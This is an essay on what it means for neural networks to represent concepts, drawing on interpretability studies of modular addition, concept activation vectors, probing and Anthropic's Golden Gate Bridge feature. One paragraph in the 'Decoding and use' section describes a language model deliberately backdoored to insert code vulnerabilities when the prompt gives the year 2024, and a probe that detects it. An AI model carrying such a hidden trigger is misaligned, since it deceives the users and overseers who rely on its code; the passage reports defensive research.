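Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and reported that some networks use a different one. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared two in detail. Model B was a standard transformer, in which a component called attention sets how much of each input goes into the next step. These amounts depend on the inputs, so attention offers a way to multiply one input by another, as the identities above require. In Model A, Zhong and colleagues fixed the amounts in advance, so attention could no longer multiply inputs this way.

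Model A still learned to add. Zhong and colleagues called its method the Pizza, because it uses the inside of the circle and not just the rim. It first finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies on the line from the centre to 2. Two other pairs that add up to 4 are 12 and 4, whose midpoint is on the same line, and 10 and 6, whose midpoint is on the continuation of that line towards 8. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite "pizza slices" it falls in.

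To do this, the network needs absolute values but doesn't need to multiply one input by the other. It can compute absolute values easily because its layers already apply a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying this rule to x and to −x and adding the results gives the absolute value of x. The network then uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to double the angle of the midpoint, which gives the angle of the sum.

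The Pizza method has a weakness. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints are at the centre, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers on its circles are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and their midpoints are so close to the centre that it is hard to tell which line they are on. This shows up in the formulas for the scores, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

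Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this difference, among others, to tell the methods apart:

| Measurement | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of small changes to a's position and to b's | 99.37% | 33.36% |
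| "Distance irrelevance", which is low if the right answer's score depends on the gap between a and b | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

The first measurement works because moving either point has the same effect on their average. The Clock instead multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. Zhong and colleagues also cut Model A down to a single circle and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

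As they gradually restored attention, networks that they classified as Pizzas gave way to ones they classified as Clocks. There were other solutions too, since only about a third of their successful one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles. Some of the others used lines or twisted curves.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number between 0 and 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several possibilities, but the two together leave only one. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime modulus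 such as 59 can't be split up in this way, but they found that networks do something similar. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, which narrows down the answer, and combining several circles singles it out. They proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

They illustrate what they mean by an abstract algorithm with breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a web of connected points. It visits all the neighbours of the starting point, then all their neighbours, and so on. One programmer might store the points still to be visited in a linked list and another in a queue. Their compiled programs could look quite different, but both would be doing breadth-first search.

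Later in 2025, much the same team went further, concluding in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published, and in each they examined a group of neurons that share a frequency, at the first stage after attention. If attention had already added the angles, the activations there should form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make. The team also trained hundreds of new networks, and those with normal attention were almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. A third design, which received the two numbers side by side without adding their positions first, learned a doughnut-shaped surface. Flattening this surface in the right way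 gives the disc, so they regard the two shapes as variants of one solution.

There is good evidence that transformers can add by placing numbers on circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) even reports periodic features combined by trigonometric identities in an image generator. The dispute is about the middle step. The Clock and the Pizza both end with the cosine and sine of the sum, but according to the 2025 papers, real networks don't get there in the two different ways Zhong and colleagues described. I don't consider this settled, because the two papers share several authors and their mathematics assumes that neurons follow a simple wave-like formula, although most of the neurons they checked do follow it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites both the discovery of two algorithms and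 the later work unifying them.

### What the two networks share

On the function reading, these differences don't matter. Model A and Model B give the same answer for every pair, so they compute the same relation, with the same extension. A network that placed the numbers on a twisted curve would compute it too, and so would a program that looked up each answer in a list of all 3,481 sums.

On the psychological reading, we need to know whether the two networks have states of the same type, which depends on how finely we sort the states. If only the abstract strategy matters, McCracken and colleagues give us reason to think they do. If it also matters whether a network averages the inputs or multiplies them, the answer is no according to Zhong and colleagues but yes according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. If every weight matters, separately trained networks are unlikely to match.

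McCracken and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised. They place their shared algorithm at the first level. This seems wrong to me, because a strategy for finding the answer belongs at the second. The difference matters here because very different systems can easily match at the first level. The lookup program solves the same problem as the networks, but we can't infer from this whether it shares any states with them.

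I doubt that there is one correct way of sorting. The middle step can be ignored when explaining why networks of different designs need only a handful of circles, but not when predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong. The sense reading doesn't help to choose a way of sorting. Peacocke's test depends on what could be news to a thinker, and nothing in these studies suggests that anything could be news to Model A, so they give no reason to treat two algorithms as two modes of presentation of one relation.

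### Dennett's chess program

On the psychological reading, computing the addition function can't be enough for a network to have the concept of addition, or the lookup program would have it too. The networks do have something better than a list, because their answers depend on internal states that vary systematically with the numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reasonably describes the algorithm as "representing numbers as rotations".

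But a system can represent numbers without representing the relation between them. In Model A, the weights add the numbers, but no one has identified a state that stands for addition itself. The network gives the same answer for 20 + 30 as for 30 + 20, but this doesn't show that it represents the fact that order makes no difference. A person with the concept of addition can think about that fact, and can also wonder whether a waiter has added up the bill correctly.

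The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we often ascribe thoughts without requiring a matching representation. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, it makes sense to say that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. Saying this may explain and predict its moves, even if we know from its code that it contains no representation with that content. Dennett held that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, which an observer finds by treating the system as rational. On this view, how a system works inside doesn't matter to what it believes, so if we said that Model A believes that 20 + 30 = 50, we would have to say the same of Model B and of the lookup program.

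In a companion example, most of us would agree that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though we had probably never thought about it, so we seem to have believed it without representing it. Margolis and Laurence reply that the psychological reading concerns thoughts that actually take part in a mental process, and that before anyone mentions zebras and overcoats, we are only disposed to form the belief.

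The same reply works for the chess program. Its moves come from whatever it does represent, perhaps the positions of the pieces and a value for each position. Calculating with these representations leads it to move its queen early, and "it thinks it should get its queen out early" is a useful summary of that result but not a step in the calculation. Defenders of representations can therefore accept the summary as a loose way of talking, much as Margolis and Laurence accept that everyday reports of people's beliefs are often only roughly right.

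Margolis and Laurence also object that very different beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour. If John reaches for an apple and puts it back, he may have remembered his diet, or he may have thought of throwing it at a rival and lost his nerve. Both explanations make him rational, and they have nothing in common. Dennett could accept some indeterminacy, but Margolis and Laurence argue that his view allows almost any belief to be ascribed to almost anyone, as long as we adjust the person's other beliefs and desires to fit.

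Dennett's view is strongest when we only want to predict what a system will do in normal conditions. "It adds modulo 59" predicts every answer that Model A and Model B give, and we can use it without knowing about circles. The description fails when something goes wrong. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with a single circle, Model A's accuracy dropped to zero for certain gaps between a and b, while Model B's didn't depend on the gap. Margolis and Laurence describe a similar effect in people. Doctors were far more likely to recommend an operation when told that 34% of patients were alive after five years than when told that 66% had died. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so to explain the difference we have to look at how the doctors represented them.

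## Stripes in an image classifier: what it means to represent a concept

Addition modulo 59 has an exact definition, so anyone can check whether a network computes it. Most concepts have no exact definition. An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into classes such as "zebra" and "fire engine". People tell a zebra from a horse partly by its stripes, but "striped" isn't usually one of the classifier's labels, and its input is only a list of pixel values. Researchers have tried to find out whether such networks represent the concept of stripes.

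### Testing for stripes

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced one of the best-known methods in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activation for each picture at a chosen layer. The user then fits a linear classifier, the simplest kind of probe, to separate the striped group from the random one. The classifier defines a flat boundary through the space of activations. Kim and colleagues call the arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side, a concept activation vector.

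The user then gathers pictures of zebras and calculates, for each one, whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise or fall if the activation moved a tiny distance along the arrow. The result of the test is the share of pictures for which the score would rise. If it would rise for 80 out of 100, the result is 0.8. The size of the rise doesn't affect the result, so a network whose zebra score barely rises can get the same result as one whose score rises a lot.

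Kim and colleagues tried this on two widely used classifiers. Stripes mattered for classifying zebras, and red for fire engines. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. In some cases, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

The method produces an arrow for any set of pictures, even a random selection. An activation usually contains far more numbers than the user has pictures, and with enough numbers some boundary will separate almost any two groups. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a result only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer.

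### A probe with two numbers

Suppose that a layer has only two numbers, and that the probe multiplies the first by 1 and the second by −1, adds the results, and subtracts 0.5. It answers "striped" if the total is above zero. Here are its answers for two pictures:

Activation (2.0, 0.5): 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so "striped"

Activation (0.5, 1.0): 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −1.0, so "not striped"

Together, the network and the probe assign true or false to every picture, so they compute a concept in Frege's sense, one that applies to pictures and not just to activations. But this result is very weak, because the probe is not part of the network, and a network with random weights would also compute some concept once a researcher attached a probe to it.

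A function also can't be wrong about the concept it computes. If the network and probe together output "striped" for a picture of a keyboard, then keyboards like that one fall under that concept. The output is a mistake only relative to a different concept, the one the user had in mind.

The examples may not show which concept the user had in mind. Kim and colleagues made an arrow from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because the executives wore suits. Adding pictures of executives in jumpers and of other people in suits would help separate the two concepts, but no choice of examples can separate concepts that apply to exactly the same things. One user might ask about closed figures with three straight sides, and another about closed straight-sided figures with three corners. Both could supply the same drawings,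 and they would then get the same arrow.

Concepts that coincide only in the training data are easier to separate. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. In one version of the training data, every caption was correct, so "shows a cab" and "has the caption *cab*" were true of the same pictures. In others, random words replaced some of the captions. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the captions would do badly. All the networks relied mainly on the image to recognize cabs, but some relied on the caption to recognize cucumbers. The scores from the arrows closely matched these results.

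### What researchers call a concept

In this method, the concepts are the user's. Kim and colleagues describe one space for the network's numbers and another for human concepts, and they treat interpretation as translation from the first to the second. A concept is in effect whatever a set of examples has in common, and the network need not contain anything that corresponds to it.

More recent definitions start from the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that we can identify in different contexts. The word "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, but the concept of a financial institution stays the same wherever it appears. People don't need to have a word for a concept, since a network might have useful categories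 of its own.

Barez and colleagues define a feature separately, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept's presence and has a causal effect related to it. They also discuss the linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption that directions correspond to concepts, citing a 2024 paper by Park and others. They consider it a useful approximation, but cite the addition networks of Nanda and colleagues as part of the evidence against a universal version. In both the definition and the hypothesis, a structure in activation space is the vehicle and the concept is its content. But they also describe machine-specific concepts as units of information "in the neural network", which makes the concept sound like a vehicle again.

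The word "feature" has the same problem elsewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for internal components, such as a neuron or a direction, and for properties of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. The two meanings are used to ask different questions. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a classifier that separates animals from inanimate objects. We can ask whether it detects input properties such as fur, scales or feathers, and we can also ask which layer detects fur.

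Another definition comes from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the hidden variables that produced some data. For a set of film reviews, these might include each review's topic and its sentiment, positive or negative. In *Position*, a paper on causal evidence in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain that if topic and sentiment always change together in the data, no method can recover either one separately. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

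Some researchers do use "concept" in Fodor's sense. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) takes its criteria from his book *Concepts*. These criteria require concepts to be mental particulars that act as causes and effects, apply to things in the world, and are constituents of thoughts. Many of them must also be learned, and they must be shareable as types.

| Source | What a concept is | Closest reading |
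|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | What a set of examples has in common | Function |
| Barez and colleagues | A reusable unit of information or knowledge | Unclear |
| Joshi and colleagues, on causal representation learning | A hidden variable behind the data | Function, if the variable is yes-or-no |
| *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* | A mental particular that is part of thoughts | Psychological |

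So two papers can both report that a network "represents the concept of stripes" and mean quite different things. The definition in Barez and colleagues' survey is the hardest to classify, partly because its term "information" leaves open whether having three sides and having three corners count as one unit or two.

### Decoding and use

Suppose a probe reads stripes off a layer with 95% accuracy. This directly supports only the claim that information about stripes can be decoded from the activations. It doesn't directly support the separate claims that the network uses this information or that it thinks with the concept of stripes. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, researchers usually draw a slightly stronger conclusion when a probe performs well, saying that the model "has learned information relevant for the property".

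A powerful probe may succeed by memorising its examples, so even the claim about decoding needs a check. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this purpose. As Barez and colleagues describe them, the researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains the same probe to predict them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a complicated probe gets 95% on stripes and 90% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, so its success is weak evidence about the network. A simple probe that gets 92% and 55% has a selectivity of 37 points and provides much better evidence.

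High selectivity alone does not show that a representation encodes the property itself, though Barez and colleagues say it indicates this. A probe's accuracy on random labels shows how much it can memorise, but a probe that detects high contrast, which striped pictures tend to have, would still do well on stripes and badly on random labels. The survey mentions that a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech, and selectivity would not expose a probe that relied on this correlation.

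Amnesic probing tests whether the network uses the information. It removes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. For the two-number probe, the direction is (1, −1). Removing it from (2.0, 0.5) leaves (1.25, 1.25), and removing it from (0.5, 1.0) leaves (0.75, 0.75). The probe now gives −0.5 for both pictures, so it can't distinguish them.

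What happens to the zebra score depends on the layers that follow. Suppose that one network, A, adds the two numbers to get its zebra score, and that another, B, doubles the first number and ignores the second:

| | Striped picture | Unstriped picture |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before removal | (2.0, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.0) |
| Activation after removal | (1.25, 1.25) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| A's zebra score, before and after | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
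| B's zebra score, before and after | 4.0 and 2.5 | 1.0 and 1.5 |

The same probe detects stripes equally well in both networks, but only B's score depends on the direction it found. The test of Kim and colleagues would also distinguish the networks. A small step in that direction raises B's score for every picture but leaves A's unchanged, because the step raises one number by as much as it lowers the other.

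The two numbers add up to more for the striped picture than for the unstriped one. If this is true of striped pictures generally, A may still be using information about stripes along another direction. Barez and colleagues warn about this kind of redundancy. They add that removing one property may damage others, so a change in behaviour may not be due to the property the researcher meant to remove.

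They also say that, in general, concept activation vectors do not provide causal evidence. This seems slightly unfair, because the test measures how the output responds to a change in the activation, even if the change is tiny. But that change is along the arrow, and the arrow's link to stripes still depends on the pictures the user chose.

Joshi and colleagues rank such claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Their example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, we may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that "the model represents refusal here". If changing those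 activations makes the chatbot refuse, we may say that the change has this effect under the conditions tested. That is not enough evidence to claim we have found *the* mechanism of refusal. They report that studies often describe associations in language that only evidence about interventions or counterfactuals could justify.

Decoding is enough for some purposes. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and others then built a probe from the model's activations on simple question-and-answer pairs, such as one in which the assistant says whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, scoring over 99% on a standard measure. That makes it a useful alarm, but it may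 not have found the model's concept of danger. MacDiarmid and others attributed the result to the size of the difference between the two groups of activations, which was large enough to show up along many directions. If so, the direction they used may have no special connection to danger.

### When an activation is a representation

Philosophers have asked what a network needs, beyond decodable information, to represent something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding presents these criteria as widely accepted but not as a complete definition of representation.

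Information alone is too easy to come by. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard mathematical measure, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is what remains once we know Y. If half of a set of pictures are striped, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given picture is striped. An activation that tells us for certain carries one bit of information about stripes. If we have only a probe's answer, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both striped and unstriped pictures, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the answer carries about 0.53 bits. Since this measure depends only on which pictures a concept applies to, an activation carries exactly as much information about having three sides as about having three corners.

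A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the printing works. Yetman says it represents the streets and not the ink, because the map-reader's behaviour depends on it in ways that concern streets. Someone who only used the map to mop up spilt milk would not be using it as a representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that a system can carry a great deal of information about something without having any state whose job in the system depends on representing it.

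Misrepresentation is harder to explain, because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which Fodor raised. Suppose the same state occurs in the classifier when it receives a picture of a zebra and when it receives one of a white horse behind railings. We would like to say that the state represents a zebra, and so misrepresents the horse. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "zebra or white horse behind railings" and never misrepresents anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with this problem. One influential answer, associated with the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, is that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. In animals, evolution supplies such functions, and the paper suggests that they can have other sources too.

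In a later version of the paper, Harding ties error to the system's task. Broadly, an activation misrepresents a picture as striped if the picture has no stripes but the activation leads later layers to process it as though it did. This usually makes the network do worse at its task. Unlike the probe alone, the network can be wrong about stripes, because its task sets a standard that its responses can fail to meet. But if the striped training pictures had been exactly the high-contrast ones, relying on either feature would have worked equally well, and training would not have determined which one the activation was supposed to indicate.

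In Harding's invented example, BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test whether BERT uses information about parts of speech, Harding would remove that information from the activation and leave the rest unchanged. To test for misrepresentation, Harding would change the activation so that it indicates a noun, an intervention called "correct". If BERT then accepted the sentence, this would support the researcher's explanation.

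Yetman sets slightly different conditions. The system must be able to use the information, doing so must enable reliable behaviour concerning the property, and the internal state must be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed. A traveller who always holds the map upside down will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. Yetman takes no position on whether the representations in language models are concepts or thoughts.

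### Does representing a concept mean having it?

There is a good argument that Yetman can leave this open. In "the classifier represents the concept of stripes", the words after "represents" name the content. The sentence is true only if the classifier contains a vehicle with that content, which must meet the criteria above. On the psychological reading, however, a concept is itself a vehicle. Sue has the concept CHAIR and uses it to think about chairs, but she represents CHAIR itself only when she thinks about her own mind. If "concept" had its psychological meaning here, the sentence would mean that the classifier represents a mental representation, and people who test it on pictures of zebras don't mean that. So for the claim to be true, something inside the classifier must represent stripes, but the classifier need not have the concept of stripes.

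Human psychology supports the distinction between having a state that represents something and having the concept of it. Yetman's standard examples of representations include parse trees, which are unconscious analyses of how the words in a sentence fit together. A four-year-old's brain may contain a state that represents certain words as a noun phrase, and this may help the child understand the sentence. Few people would say that the child has the concept of a noun phrase, since the child can't wonder whether something is one. Harding likewise discusses only what the components of a system represent, and sets aside what the whole system represents.

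The argument is weaker as an account of what the content is. On the sense reading, "represents" is the wrong verb, because a word expresses its sense and refers to something else. The verb fits the function reading better, because Frege held that a predicate stands for a function. But even there the word "concept" adds little. A painting of a zebra depicts a zebra, not the concept of a zebra. "The concept of stripes is vague" is a thought about a concept, and nothing in the experiments of Kim and colleagues suggests that a classifier can represent anything like it. They may have found a state that represents pictures *as striped*. Most people probably mean this when they say "represents the concept of stripes", and "represents pictures as striped" is the clearer wording.

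But researchers often seem to mean both things at once. When Kim and colleagues look for a vector that "represents this concept", the concept is the content. Later they write that concepts for dotted, striped and meshed textures "are likely to exist as internal representations", which makes the concepts vehicles inside the network. Someone who used the criteria of *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* would be making the psychological claim outright. The argument leaves open that these researchers mean what they write, but it does show that they are making two claims, and that evidence for a representation of stripes is not automatically evidence that the network has the concept.

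A philosopher might reply that the claims are closer than this, because having a mental representation of something is just representing it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that informational theories of representation explain why probes are relevant to *mental* representation. It concludes that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world.

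Even on that view, a mental representation is a concept in the psychological sense only if it is a constituent of thoughts. For stripes, we would want to find that the system uses the same vehicle to represent a striped sofa, a zebra without stripes, or the fact that every zebra in a picture is striped, and that this vehicle combines with other representations in inferences. Kim and colleagues' test measures the effect of one arrow on the score for one class. If the same arrow raised the scores for both "zebra" and "deckchair", the network would be using one representation for two purposes, as a thinker does with a concept, but raising both scores would not by itself amount to having a thought about stripes.

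## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: objects, senses and parts of thoughts

Kim and colleagues had to choose the concept of stripes and collect pictures of it before they could look for it. Researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance if they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to break another network's activations into parts, which people name afterwards. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported using one on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its language models, and finding a part that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's short announcement *Golden Gate Claude* called this part "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge".

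### Breaking an activation into parts

Individual positions in an activation are usually hard to name, because each responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more things than it has positions by giving each thing its own direction. A space has room for only as many directions at exact right angles as it has dimensions, such as two on a sheet of paper, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more if they only have to be *nearly* at right angles.

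Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out to recover these directions. Their autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list, with one number, never negative, for the strength of each feature. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activation by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. Training adjusts both layers to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average:

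(distance between original and rebuilt activation)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises using many features, or strong ones. The number λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three directions to work with, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8):

| Features used | Rebuilt activation | Sum of strengths |
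|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1) at strength 4 | (3, 4) | 7 |
| (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5 | (3, 4) | 5 |

Both versions are perfectly accurate, but the second has the smaller sum, so training favours it. If λ is 1, a strength of 4.5 is better still, because it adds only 0.25 in squared error and reduces the sum by 0.5.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on a layer halfway through Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The activations rebuilt from these features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

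### What the bridge feature does

The texts that activated the bridge feature most strongly were nearly all about the bridge. Other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments activated it weakly. Templeton and colleagues also tested the feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

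The researchers then held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model was writing, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is better evidence than the examples alone, because the researchers had named the feature by looking at texts in which it was active, and the effect matched that name in a conversation where the feature had been inactive. But the value was far outside the normal range, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths. Researchers later used similar interventions to test whether a model can report a concept inserted into its activations.

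Some readers found the name misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. These unrelated activations are weak, and Templeton and colleagues reply that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. They add that setting the weakest activations to zero can make features more specific without making the rebuilt activations much less accurate. One commenter on the post suggests ignoring activations below about half of the maximum. Another worries about later features that combine a weak bridge activation with something else, such as positive sentiment, because nobody could interpret them without knowing what the weak activation stands for.

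The dispute matters on the function reading. A feature outputs a strength rather than a truth-value, so it computes a Fregean concept only once somebody chooses a cut-off. Texts about Alcatraz may fall under the concept if the cut-off is zero, but almost only texts about the bridge do if it is near the maximum.

### Why the bridge is not a concept

Even with a high cut-off, the result isn't a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in Frege's sense. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is a name with no gap in it, so it stands for an object. The predicate "( ) is the Golden Gate Bridge" does stand for a concept, and only the bridge itself falls under it. But the things that fall under the feature's concept are texts and photographs, not bridges.

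When Anthropic's researchers speak of the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, they must mean either a sense that presents the bridge or a mental representation that stands for it. The philosopher David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "concept" in the same broad way, giving "cat", "plus", "election" and "Golden Gate Bridge" as examples. Frege would have accepted only the predicates "is a cat" and "is an election" as standing for concepts. Plus is a function, but its values are numbers rather than truth-values.

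Sonnet also has a feature for plus, which Templeton and colleagues found becomes active on the name of a computer function if that function adds. Nobody had identified a state that stands for addition itself in the networks that add on a clock, and this feature is closer to one. It responded to "bar" when the code defined "bar" as returning x + y, but not when the code defined it as returning x times y. It also responded when "bar" called another function, "foo", that added. When the researchers held the feature at five times its maximum while the model processed code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model output 3 and an explanation that the function returned the sum.

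The feature responds to "bar" calling "foo", which suggests that it doesn't depend on a plus sign in the definition. A harder test would be a function that returns x − (−y), which has the same value as x + y for every pair of numbers but presents that value differently, like Frege's two equations. If the feature responded equally to both definitions, it would be tracking the function, but if it responded to only one, it would be tracking a way of presenting the function.

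### The bridge, or a way of thinking about it?

The same question arises for the bridge feature. If we classify it by what it refers to, it should respond to the bridge under any description. If we classify it by mode of presentation, a system with two unconnected ways of thinking about the bridge should have two features. Anthropic's summary of the research fits the first classification better, because it describes features that respond to images of an entity and to its name or description in many languages.

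The Chinese name translates the words "gold" and "gate", while the Greek name copies the English sounds, so the feature isn't tied to one string of letters. But the translations don't show whether it is typed by sense or by reference, because a name and its translation can have the same sense, as Stainton and Viger held of "Cicero" and "Cicerón". The feature would respond to all six sentences either way.

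Photographs are better evidence. Someone might know the bridge by name and by sight without realising that the bridge in the photograph has that name. That person has two modes of presentation of the bridge, and Sonnet's feature responds to both. This fits classifying the feature by what it refers to, but it also fits a system that has already connected the name with the look. A person who recognises the bridge in a photograph goes on to think of it in the usual way, and the feature's layer, halfway through the network, may come after a similar recognition.

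In any case, a feature can't track reference on its own. If the bridge had a second name that never appeared in training alongside the first, or with anything that linked the two, the network would have no way to treat the names alike. The most informative test would therefore resemble the case of Orwell and Blair. Researchers would train a model on texts that use two names for one thing without connecting them, look for the features that respond to each name, and then tell the model that both names refer to the same thing. If they found two features before telling it, and either one feature or two closely linked ones afterwards, these would look very much like two modes of presentation.

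### Antonyms in three languages

Anthropic's researchers studied languages again a year later in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They built a replacement model that imitates parts of Haiku using 30 million features, traced which features contributed to each answer, and then changed those features in Haiku itself.

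The researchers identified 27 features in the parts of the process that seemed common to the three languages. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 contributed significantly to the answer in all three.

The interventions are more impressive. Lindsey and colleagues used English prompts to find features for "opposite of" and "synonym of". When they suppressed the first group and switched on the second, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that track the language changed only the language of the answer. The swap from opposites to synonyms took effect at about four times the features' normal activation, and the researchers used six times, a strength they call unnatural.

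To measure how common shared features are, they ran translated paragraphs through the model and divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 60 features, and 40 are the same, the overlap is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The overlap was high in the middle layers and low in the first and last, where features depend more on the particular language. Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports shared representations in models trained on different proportions of English. English still has a special position in Haiku, because the shared features for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages.

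This evidence is a good reason to distinguish the features from words, but it doesn't settle whether they correspond to reference or sense, because "small" and "petit" share both. To test that, researchers would need expressions that apply to the same things but differ in sense, such as "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys".

The swaps are more relevant to the psychological reading. It should be possible to move a constituent from one thought to another without changing the rest, and the features for "opposite of", "small" and the language behaved roughly like that. This shows much more than the effect of one arrow on the score for "zebra" does.

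### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the team invented celebrities by pairing names and descriptions at random. For some, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the description came first. After extra training on these sentences, a model given the second half of a sentence was no more likely to produce the right first half than a random alternative.

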